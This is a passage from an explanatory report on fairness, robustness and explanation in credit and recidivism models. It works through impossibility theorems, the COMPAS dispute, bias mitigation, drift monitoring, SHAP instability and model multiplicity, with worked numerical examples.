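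Suppose the lender instead raises B's approval rate to 65 percent by approving 40 more people. If all 40 would repay, the lender approves 92 percent of repayers in B but only 75 percent in A. If all 40 would default, it approves 50 percent of defaulters in B but only 25 percent in A. Any mixture of repayers and defaulters also makes the error rates unequal. Whenever repayment rates differ, a lender can equalise both selection and error rates only by approving repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes the model useless for telling them apart.

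Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions, which for a lender would be:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
3. Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

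All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who would repay. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its repayers and *x* that of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal *p*, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

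The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement, but it doesn't establish which condition to give up.

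### The COMPAS dispute

Both this theorem and a related one grew out of an argument about COMPAS, the rearrest score. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores with later arrest records in Broward County, Florida. Treating medium and high scores as a prediction of rearrest within two years, it found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
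| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated medium or high (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share arrested again (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the predictive values were roughly equal, so a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values were both correct.

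Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. If *p* is the rearrest rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different *p*, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR. The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If COMPAS had a predictive value of 61 percent (the overall figure) and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both groups, its false positive rates would still be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

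*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36 to 45 percent. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, but it barely affected the error rates ProPublica had relied on.

Which measure matters more depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose judges hold everyone rated medium or high for 30 days longer than everyone rated low. Among people who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants (30 times the 21.4-point difference in false positive rates). Equal predictive value would not prevent this difference. But if a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment, a false positive may be harmless and a false negative may deprive someone of support. Calibration also matters to judges, because if the same score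 meant different risks for different groups, they would have an incentive to consider race when reading it. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and the people who run the courts have to choose between the measures because the formula does not determine which matters more.

### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

Bias mitigation means changing the data, training, scores or cut-offs to reduce a measured gap. One way to change the data is reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012. It gives each record a weight so that, in the weighted data, outcome and group are unrelated:

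weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the lending example, A makes up 60 percent of applicants, and 72 percent of all applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, repayers from A would be 43.2 percent of all applicants. They are 48 percent, so each gets a weight of 43.2/48 = 0.9. Defaulters from A get 1.4, repayers from B 1.2 and defaulters from B 0.7. In the weighted records, both groups have a 72 percent repayment rate. However, the true rates are still 80 and 60 percent, so a model trained on these records will tend to overestimate B's chances of repaying and underestimate A's. This is an improvement only if the recorded difference was misleading or the lender is willing to accept the errors. Weighting doesn't guarantee equal approval rates either, because the model can still use other differences between the groups.

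Adversarial training changes how the model learns. One model predicts repayment while another, the adversary, tries to guess the applicant's group from the prediction. If *L* is the predictor's error and *K* the adversary's, the predictor adjusts itself to minimise

*L* − λ*K*.

Adversarial training rewards a model for predicting repayment well and for making a person's group hard for a second model, the adversary, to guess. The developer chooses λ, the weight on hiding the group, and a larger value usually reduces the gap between groups more but also lowers accuracy more. Training pushes the groups towards equal selection rates if the adversary receives only the prediction, and towards equal error rates if it also receives whether the person repaid. Constrained training limits the gap more directly, by searching for the most accurate model whose gap stays below a set level.

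Group-specific cut-offs can be applied without changing the model. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with an estimated default risk above 10 percent. To approve more people in group B, it could raise that group's limit to 13 percent. This takes little work and is precise, since the lender can calculate the cut-off that gives the approval rate it wants. But an applicant with an estimated risk of 12 percent would then be approved in group B and refused in group A.

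Of these methods, only group-specific cut-offs need the applicant's protected trait at decision time. That makes them the riskiest legally, because deciding by group is disparate treatment. Reweighting and adversarial training use the trait only while the model is learning, so two applicants with identical files get the same decision. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* nevertheless considers any method that explicitly uses protected traits in training unlikely to be acceptable for US lending, even if the purpose is to make decisions fairer, but Black and colleagues think a thorough legal review might clear most such methods.

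Fear of liability has shaped practice. Many of the institutions that Black and colleagues studied separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. One engineer said that developers whose model failed the test were told to change it but not allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know how. Another institution gives developers an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could infer the demographic information. These arrangements keep race out of the model, but they also make racial disparities harder to reduce.

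### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) is another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. In the last step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff tries to show that an LDA exists, and lenders may look for one in advance to avoid such a case. The search is promising because different models can be equally accurate, which is called multiplicity, and some of them may approve more people from the protected group.

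Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues asked relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has narrowed. This worked reasonably well when models had few inputs, but in a complex model the remaining inputs can often stand in for the removed one. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. They use protected traits only to compare finished models, which their lawyers find easier to accept.

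How much performance a lender must give up to reduce a disparity is unsettled. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several official wordings of the standard, including "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose". The online lender Upstart and its outside monitor disagreed on this question. Some firms reject any loss. An interviewee in Black and colleagues' study objected that such firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet reject the same loss when it would reduce a disparity. The objection is persuasive unless the firm can show that the two losses differ in cost.

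In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue that measurements alone cannot identify a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA). After a lender has used a model, a plaintiff could write a rule that approves everyone known to have repaid in the lender's old data, and the same share of each group among its recent applicants. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They therefore define an LDA as a model that one can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider, for example, whether a plaintiff's complex model had merely memorised the data.

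Which data to use for this projection depends on the court's purpose. If two models looked the same before launch and the lender happened to choose the one that turned out worse, later data do not show that the lender did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues would judge past conduct by what the lender could have known at the time. But if the court wants to prevent future harm, ignoring the later data makes little sense.

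They also examine the defence that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. A model's utility is the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, which in the lending example is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would have a utility of 1 but would approve 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B. The way to close that gap that loses the least utility is to refuse 120 of A's repayers, which lowers utility to 600/720, or 0.83. For any model with a utility of 0.83 or less, including this lender's, there is therefore a decision rule with the same utility and no gap. This refutes the claim that no better rule could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one, because the ideal rule requires knowing in advance who will repay.

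Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. Laufer and colleagues proved this even for a firm with full information about its applicants, but they also proved that such a firm can efficiently get as close as it likes. The difficulty is therefore little excuse for firms if the law requires only significant improvements. In their tests on public data, retraining a model up to 100 times modestly reduced the gap between groups on one dataset and had no clear effect on a smaller one. The model with the smallest gap in the evaluation data often didn't have the smallest gap on new records, so a firm that searches honestly will sometimes reject a model that would have done better. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

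A lender also needs to know when it may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) compare the cost of training one more model with the expected reduction in the gap between groups. If each model costs $500 and the lender values a one-point reduction at $50,000, it should stop once the expected gain falls below 0.01 points. The lender doesn't know the true expected gain, so the researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability, which the lender could show to a court. In their tests, the gains were tiny after about 60 models. The limit applies only to repeating the same training process, so it cannot rule out a better model built from different inputs. The stopping point also depends on the dollar value the lender chooses for reducing the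 gap.

### When the lender does not know who is in which group

All these measures require data on group membership. Outside mortgages, US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. Kumar and colleagues point out that lenders may still ask voluntary questions if they use the answers only to test themselves. Lenders rarely do this, perhaps because the answers could help people sue them.

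Lenders and regulators infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are (0.4 × 3) to (0.6 × 1), or 2 to 1, so BISG gives her a 67 percent probability of being Black. A tester can count her as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white applicant, or assign her to the more likely group.

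Mistakes in inferring race can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of Black applicants and 70 percent of white applicants, for an AIR of 0.71. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are white, and a tenth of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates will be 54 and 68 percent. The AIR rises to 0.79, although no decision has changed. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that inferred race can substantially understate disparities. Errors can also exaggerate disparities. If BISG tends to mislabel Black people who live in wealthy white neighbourhoods, those it labels correctly may be poorer than Black applicants as a whole.

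BISG also affects which groups get attention. Black and colleagues report that testing mostly covers race and sex, and that lenders have no comparable method for inferring traits such as disability. They add that regulators' acceptance of inferred race gives lenders a reason not to collect actual data on race.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Equal error rates and equal predictive value both compare decisions with an outcome, which developers call the label. If the label reflects past discrimination, a model can satisfy either measure and still be unfair. This risk is clearest when the label is an earlier human decision. A hiring model that learns to predict whom managers promoted will reproduce the managers' prejudices, and some of the predictions counted as errors may be fairer than the managers' decisions.

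COMPAS predicts arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit another offence, but the police catch 80 percent of offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded rates will be 32 and 24 percent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, and checking it against more arrest records will not reveal the error. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it does not require labels, which is one argument for using this measure when the labels are suspect.

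Default is a more objective label, but past lending can distort it too. If a lender once charged one group higher interest, some people in that group may have defaulted because of the larger payments. Lenders also see outcomes only for people they approved. If loan officers used to accept only the safest applicants from group B, the group B borrowers on file will look more reliable than group B applicants in general, and a model trained on them may underestimate the group's risk.

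Missing outcomes also complicate the search for alternatives, because nobody can directly measure how accurate a new model would be for people the old one refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for this situation. The test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that no alternative could improve fairness or accuracy for either group without worsening another of these measures. A lender can pass even if a better alternative exists, because the dataset may be too small or patchy to reveal it.

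## Robustness of predictions, bias corrections and explanations

Robustness is the degree to which a stated property holds under a stated change, so a vendor that calls its model "robust" has claimed little until it names both. A lender's model might rank applicants well throughout a recession while the gap between groups widens, or the gap might stay the same while the reasons in the refusal letters change.

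Lenders face several kinds of change:

- Distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was built on and the one it now decides about. For example, the lender expands into a new state, or unemployment rises.
- Noisy data misdescribes people who have not changed, as when a credit bureau attaches a stranger's missed payment to an applicant's file.
- Adaptation happens when applicants learn what the model rewards. If many of them open extra cards to lower the share of their credit they use, that share may stop predicting repayment.
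- Hostile inputs are values that someone has chosen to force a particular decision, such as an income inflated by just enough to pass.

Passing a test for one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the others. For example, adding random errors to incomes shows how the model copes with careless typing, but little about how it copes with a fraudster who searches for a false entry that will get the decision they want.

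### Watching for drift before outcomes arrive

A lender that defines default over 12 months must wait 12 months to learn how accurate its estimates were. In the meantime it can check whether today's applicants resemble those in the data behind the model. The usual statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as

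PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here *qⱼ* is the share of people in band *j* when the lender built the model, and *Pⱼ* is the share now. Suppose the lender divides applicants by length of credit history:

| Credit history | Then | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(35/20) = 0.084 |
| 3 to 10 years | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(45/50) = 0.005 |
| Over 10 years | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(20/30) = 0.041 |
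| PSI | | | 0.130 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The change at this lender is small by that rule.

The rule ignores the number of applicants and bands. With 100 applicants and ten equal bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. Ordinary significance tests can reject stability over very small shifts, because banks score so many people. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 percent, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) turns the PSI into a statistical test, but warns that one very small band can dominate the total and set off a false alarm.

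A more basic limitation is that the PSI does not measure outcomes. If a recession makes people with the same files more likely to default, the PSI stays at zero while the model's estimates become too low. A high PSI can also be harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that checks everyone's record for marketing purposes. This adds an enquiry to every file, so a model in which enquiries increase estimated risk gives higher estimates although nobody has become riskier. The index does not show whether the people or the measurements changed, so someone has to investigate the cause.

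A lender can't quickly tell from outcomes whether a model's risk estimates are accurate. If 100 borrowers have an average estimated default risk of 5 percent, the lender expects five defaults, but even if the estimates are accurate, eight or more borrowers will default about one time in eight.

### How a recession can undo a bias correction

Suppose a lender has tuned its model to an adverse impact ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. It approves 78 percent of the people who would repay and 18 percent of those who would default, in both groups. Then a recession hits group B harder:

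| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80% | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Repayers approved | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Defaulters approved | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Approval rate | 66% | 63% | 54% | 45% |

The ratio falls from 54/66, or 0.82, to 45/63, or 0.71, although nobody has touched the model or the cut-off. A group's approval rate is

(share who would repay × share of repayers approved) + (share who would default × share of defaulters approved),

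so it moves whenever the first share does. For group B after the recession, that gives 0.45 × 78 + 0.55 × 18 = 45 percent.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that, in general, error rates that were equal across groups stay exactly equal if only the groups' repayment shares change. Approval rates that were equal become unequal unless the model is useless or the repayment shares happen to change in one exact proportion. Equal predictive value is also fragile. In the example, the gap between the groups' repayment rates among approved applicants grows from 8 to 15 percentage points.

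The result assumes that repayers and defaulters within each group have the same kinds of files as before. A recession could easily break this assumption. If people with spotless records lose their jobs and default, defaulters' files will look better than they used to, and the model will approve more than 18 percent of defaulters. In the extreme case, the mix of files stays the same and only the risk of default for a given file changes. Approval rates and the ratio of 0.82 then don't change, but the error rates do. A lender therefore has to predict what kind of shift is coming to know which fairness measure will be robust.

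Where the assumption holds, it partly makes up for the missing outcomes. A lender that sees group B's approval rate fall to 45 percent can infer, without waiting a year, that 45 percent of the group's applicants would repay, since (45 − 18)/(78 − 18) = 0.45. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset each group's cut-off and restore equal approval rates. They tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. In US lending, it would face the legal objection to group-specific cut-offs.

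Earlier studies with real data found that fairness transfers unreliably. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on US census surveys to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They adjusted each model to give Black and white people positive predictions equally often in one state, then tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap varied widely and unpredictably. The results over time were more reassuring. A national model from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap barely changed. However, the US economy grew throughout those years, so this is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a recession.

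Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American patients like those in its training data, but 12.86 points on patients in Colombia. The two datasets differed in the patients' ages, the mix of conditions and the images themselves, so no standard guarantee about fairness under shift applied. In a second test, the researchers took a model that predicts long stays in general intensive care units and applied it to cardiac units. The gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being served worse than others to being served better. A monitor that tracked only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal. Amsterdam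 had a similar experience when it ran a live pilot of a welfare model that it had corrected for bias.

### Training against attacks

Developers defend a model against hostile inputs by attacking it during training. At each step, software searches for the small change to each record that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered record. This technique is called "adversarial training", as is the bias-reduction method in which a second model predicts the applicant's group, but the two have different purposes.

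Adversarial training can harm some categories more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, applied it to a standard set of small photographs. On unaltered pictures, the error rate rose from 1.8 to 6.1 percent for cars and from 11.3 to 34.8 percent for cats. Cats also gained less protection. The trained model correctly classified only 17 percent of attacked cat pictures, compared with about two-thirds of attacked car pictures. Xu and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical case with one tightly clustered category and one more spread out. They proved that adversarial training moves the decision boundary in a way that helps the tightly clustered category, which is easier to classify, and hurts the other. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found gaps between categories even after ordinary training, and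 adversarial training tended to widen them. *GF-Score* (2026) surveys the many remedies proposed since, including giving more weight to weak categories and varying the strength of the attack by category.

These gaps are between the classes a model predicts. In lending, an example would be more errors on repayers than on defaulters, which is different from a gap between men and women. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the gap between men and women on 1994 census records, again predicting who earned more than $50,000. An ordinary linear model predicted high earnings for men 19 percentage points more often than for women, and an attack on numeric fields such as working hours widened the gap to 24 points. After training against attacks, the gap was 18 points without an attack and 19 with one. The defence prevented most of the widening but barely reduced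 the original gap.

When Rivas and Frank trained the model with a limit on the gap, the gap under attack fell to 9 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high and low earners, dropped from 72 to 67 percent. The limit also reversed another disparity, in which the model had recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 16 points. With the limit, it recognised the women more often by 3 points, and a small neural network did so by 10 points.

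The evidence is mixed. Rivas and Frank cite earlier work on the same dataset in which training against attacks worsened a measure based on error rates. Their own linear model showed a similar result on unattacked records, where the gap in recognising high earners grew from 12 to 17 points. The dataset is also a poor guide to lending. Ding and colleagues point out that its $50,000 income threshold was high for 1994, when 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women in the data earned less, and that the measured size of gaps depends heavily on the threshold.

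Bias correction can make decisions less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites research in which bias correction moved people closer, on average, to the decision boundary, so a smaller change to a person's record was enough to flip the result.

### The same applicant, a different explanation

An explanation can change even when the applicant, the model and the decision stay the same. One cause is a change of baseline. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case, and switching the baseline from zero to the average can reverse the sign of most attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* does not count this as a failure if the user states which baseline they chose, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. That is a fair defence of baselines, but it doesn't cover sampling noise, because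 two runs with the same settings address the same question.

SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values from random samples. Hwang, Lee and Rosenblatt (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it on the same models and cases with realistic amounts of computing. The order of the top inputs changed substantially between runs, and even the first could change, including when the model was confident. The usual measure of distance between two sets of attributions understated the problem, because a small numerical change can swap two inputs with close values. This matters for lenders because a refusal letter is based on the order. A lender can fix the random seed to make its letters repeatable, but another seed would have been just as legitimate. Taking more samples reduces the noise itself.

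Retraining the model adds further instability. If two inputs are strongly correlated, the trained model may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stay stable across retraining and order every pair of inputs all at once. In its example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debts to income, and the reason given in a refusal letter could depend on the random seed used in training. The most important input changed with retraining in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. A lender can avoid the conflict by reporting the two inputs as tied or grouping them, but this makes the letter less specific.

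In real credit models, the most important inputs may be ranked more consistently than those of middling importance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, while the rankings of middling inputs varied more between models. These rankings were across all customers, and rankings for one person could vary more. A letter that gives four reasons for a credit decision often has to include some of these middling inputs.

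Explanation methods also disagree with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy was a factor in favour of refusal according to one method and a factor against it according to another. The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, using measures such as the share of the top five inputs that two methods had in common. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders.

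Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless, because a method that measures the slope near an applicant and one that measures her distance from a baseline should give different answers. But users don't choose between methods based on what they measure. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare users the choice, but methods that agree can still both be misleading.

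### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An applicant cannot tell from a SHAP attribution whether earning more would lower her estimated default risk. Suppose income is a model's only input, her estimated risk is 20 percent at an income of $40,000, and the average for the reference group is 12 percent. SHAP then attributes 8 points to her income. Two models can both fit these figures even if earning $45,000 would lower her estimated risk to 17 percent in one and raise it to 23 percent in the other. Her attribution is the same in both because the models also differ at other incomes, in ways that keep the reference group's average at 12 percent.

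Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is "complete", meaning that attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, and "linear". The latter means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
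2. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. In the example, some people in the reference group must earn well above or below $40,000.
3. The model comes from a rich enough family. It must be possible for it to behave in either of the suspected ways near the applicant and to bend freely elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "more income lowers the risk" and "more income raises it". Let *a* be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and *b* the guaranteed chance of accepting the second when that is true. The theorem states that

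*a* + *b* ≤ 1,

which is what a coin toss achieves. The guarantee covers every model in the family, so the theorem leaves open that attributions work well for the models lenders actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on standard datasets and used SHAP to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. It did little better than chance. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain slopes sometimes did better.

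The theorem does not apply to linear models. It also matters little if the lender has built the model so that more income can never raise the estimated risk, because the direction of the effect is then known in advance. SHAP still correctly divides the difference between this applicant and the baseline, but "income contributed 8 points" does not justify advice about income. For such advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which a lender can easily do. To tell the applicant whether $5,000 more would help, it can enter an income of $45,000 and check the result.

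In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions in other cases that the applicant's own result left possible. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a low limit. Similarly, "you would have been approved with $5,000 more" implies nothing about $6,000 more if the model's output can change direction arbitrarily fast, but it becomes informative once the lender guarantees a maximum rate of change. Limiting how sharply a model can respond to small changes can therefore make it more stable and its explanations more informative. This supports part of Rudin's case for simple models, although a complicated model with a known limit would have the same advantages.

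Günther and colleagues also cite research in which explanation providers made explanations misleading on purpose.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Multiplicity means that an applicant's result may depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender happened to pick. If two models are each wrong about 30 percent of people, but never about the same person, they disagree about 60 percent. The more their errors overlap, the less they disagree.

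In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how much people's risk ratings depend on the choice of model. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built 78 points-based models that performed almost equally well and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time. All 78 models agreed on about 70 percent of these people. For the other 30 percent or so, most of whom were close to the cut-off, the rating depended on which model was used.

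The models agreed this often despite giving very different points to the same factors. Two officials could therefore give an inmate the same rating but cite different reasons, so stable decisions do not prove that explanations are stable. The agreement may also be unusually high. Singh and Castillo required every model to lower the score for progress in rehabilitation, which excluded many alternatives. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS, found more disagreement. Adding models to the set can only increase the number of contested cases.

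Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the models produces, citing the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant. Compared with using a single points-based model, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. The current RisCanvi model misses 84 percent of reoffenders.

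A lender has no such principle to follow, and approving everyone whom any model would approve could be expensive. Averaging the models would make the result depend less on any one of them, but the average is harder to explain. A lender could also send contested cases to a loan officer, much as the lender in the first example reviews estimates near its cut-off. This helps only if the officer has information the models lack, because otherwise the officer's choice would be arbitrary too.

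### Is arbitrariness itself a wrong?

A lender claims that the people it refuses are worse risks. But if an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant, accuracy cannot justify choosing the model that refused her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this with a borrowed phrase, "crisis of justifiability". *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes a similar complaint about medicine, where a patient's predicted outcome may depend on a random seed.

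One reply is that people accept many rules that could reasonably have been different. A lender must draw its line somewhere, and careful loan officers also disagree about borderline cases. If an applicant's risk is close to 10 percent, the evidence may not show which side of the line she belongs on. Choosing one good model and applying it to everyone at least treats applicants consistently.

This reply is persuasive when an applicant can go to another lender that uses a different model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes such cases from those in law and medicine, where one decision has high stakes and no equivalent alternative exists. Lending can become similar if every lender buys the same vendor's model, because the same accident of training then affects the applicant's result at each lender, and consistency makes her position worse. The reply also fails if the letter presents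 a borderline result as a firm finding about her. Under Bovens's definition, the lender has to justify its conduct, and to do so honestly it would have to disclose that the case could have gone either way.

Multiplicity also lets companies find less discriminatory alternatives, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) connects it to the legal argument that they should have to search for them. A lender can justify choosing the equally accurate model with the smallest gap between groups, but it still has no better explanation for an individual whom another model would have approved. Research cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) found that imposing fairness measures on groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary, and that people generally regard this as unfair.

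The size of the harm is uncertain because most studies count disagreements between models, not between final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that research has rarely tested whether these disagreements affect the decisions people make. A reviewer who gives the score little weight may reach the same decision whichever model is used, whereas a fixed cut-off turns every disagreement into a different decision.

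## Whether explanations help people find and correct bias

Many researchers recommend explanation tools as a remedy for bias. Their argument has three premises: a biased model's explanation shows the bias, a person reviewing the decision recognises it, and that person then corrects the decision or the model.

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a case in which explanations seem to have helped researchers find and address bias. The researchers trained several models to predict which juvenile offenders would offend again. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, which are facts about a young person that do not change, and the researchers could then try ways to reduce the bias. This is good evidence that explanations can lead an expert to a suspicious input, but a model's reliance on fixed facts does not prove that it treats one group worse than another.

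### When the model does not use group membership

Suppose a lender's model uses only postcode. It approves everyone in certain areas, where 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B live, and refuses everyone else. The adverse impact ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. Because group membership is not an input, its attribution is zero for every applicant. Every refusal letter would accurately give postcode as the only reason.

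A reviewer who knows where the two groups live might suspect the postcode, but the explanation doesn't provide that knowledge. The conditional version of SHAP does better because it can attribute part of a decision to an input that the model ignores. If the groups are the same size, the lender approves 60 percent of all applicants. Learning that a refused applicant belongs to B lowers her expected chance of approval to 40 percent, and then learning her postcode lowers it to zero. Averaging the effects over both orders of learning these facts attributes −10 percentage points to group and −50 to postcode. But the lender needs data on group membership to calculate this, and it could have used that data to compare approval rates directly.

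Explanations can also suggest bias where there is none. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, discuss standardised tests for college admission, which richer applicants can retake and pay to prepare for. If this raised their scores by 50 points without making them better students, a model that added 50 points to the scores of a poorer group would predict college success more accurately than a model that ignored group, and would treat the poorer group better. An explanation of that model would still show a large attribution for group membership. A low attribution for a protected trait is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal selection rates.

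### Attributing the gap itself

Explanations can address the gap between groups instead of individual decisions. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) accept that ordinary explanation tools do not reliably indicate whether a model is fair. They instead use Shapley's rule to divide a model's overall unfairness among its inputs. This method works even if the model does not use the protected trait.

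For a gap in average scores, the calculation is simple. Each applicant's attributions add up to her score minus a shared baseline, so

average score in B − average score in A = Σᵢ (average φᵢ in B − average φᵢ in A).

Suppose a model estimates an average default risk of 8 percent for group A and 14 percent for group B, and A makes up two-thirds of applicants, so the overall average is 10 percent. The 6-point gap might divide as follows:

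| Input | Average attribution in A | Average attribution in B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −1.5 | +3 | 4.5 |
| Missed payments | −1 | +2 | 3 |
| Time in current job | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | −2 | +4 | 6 |

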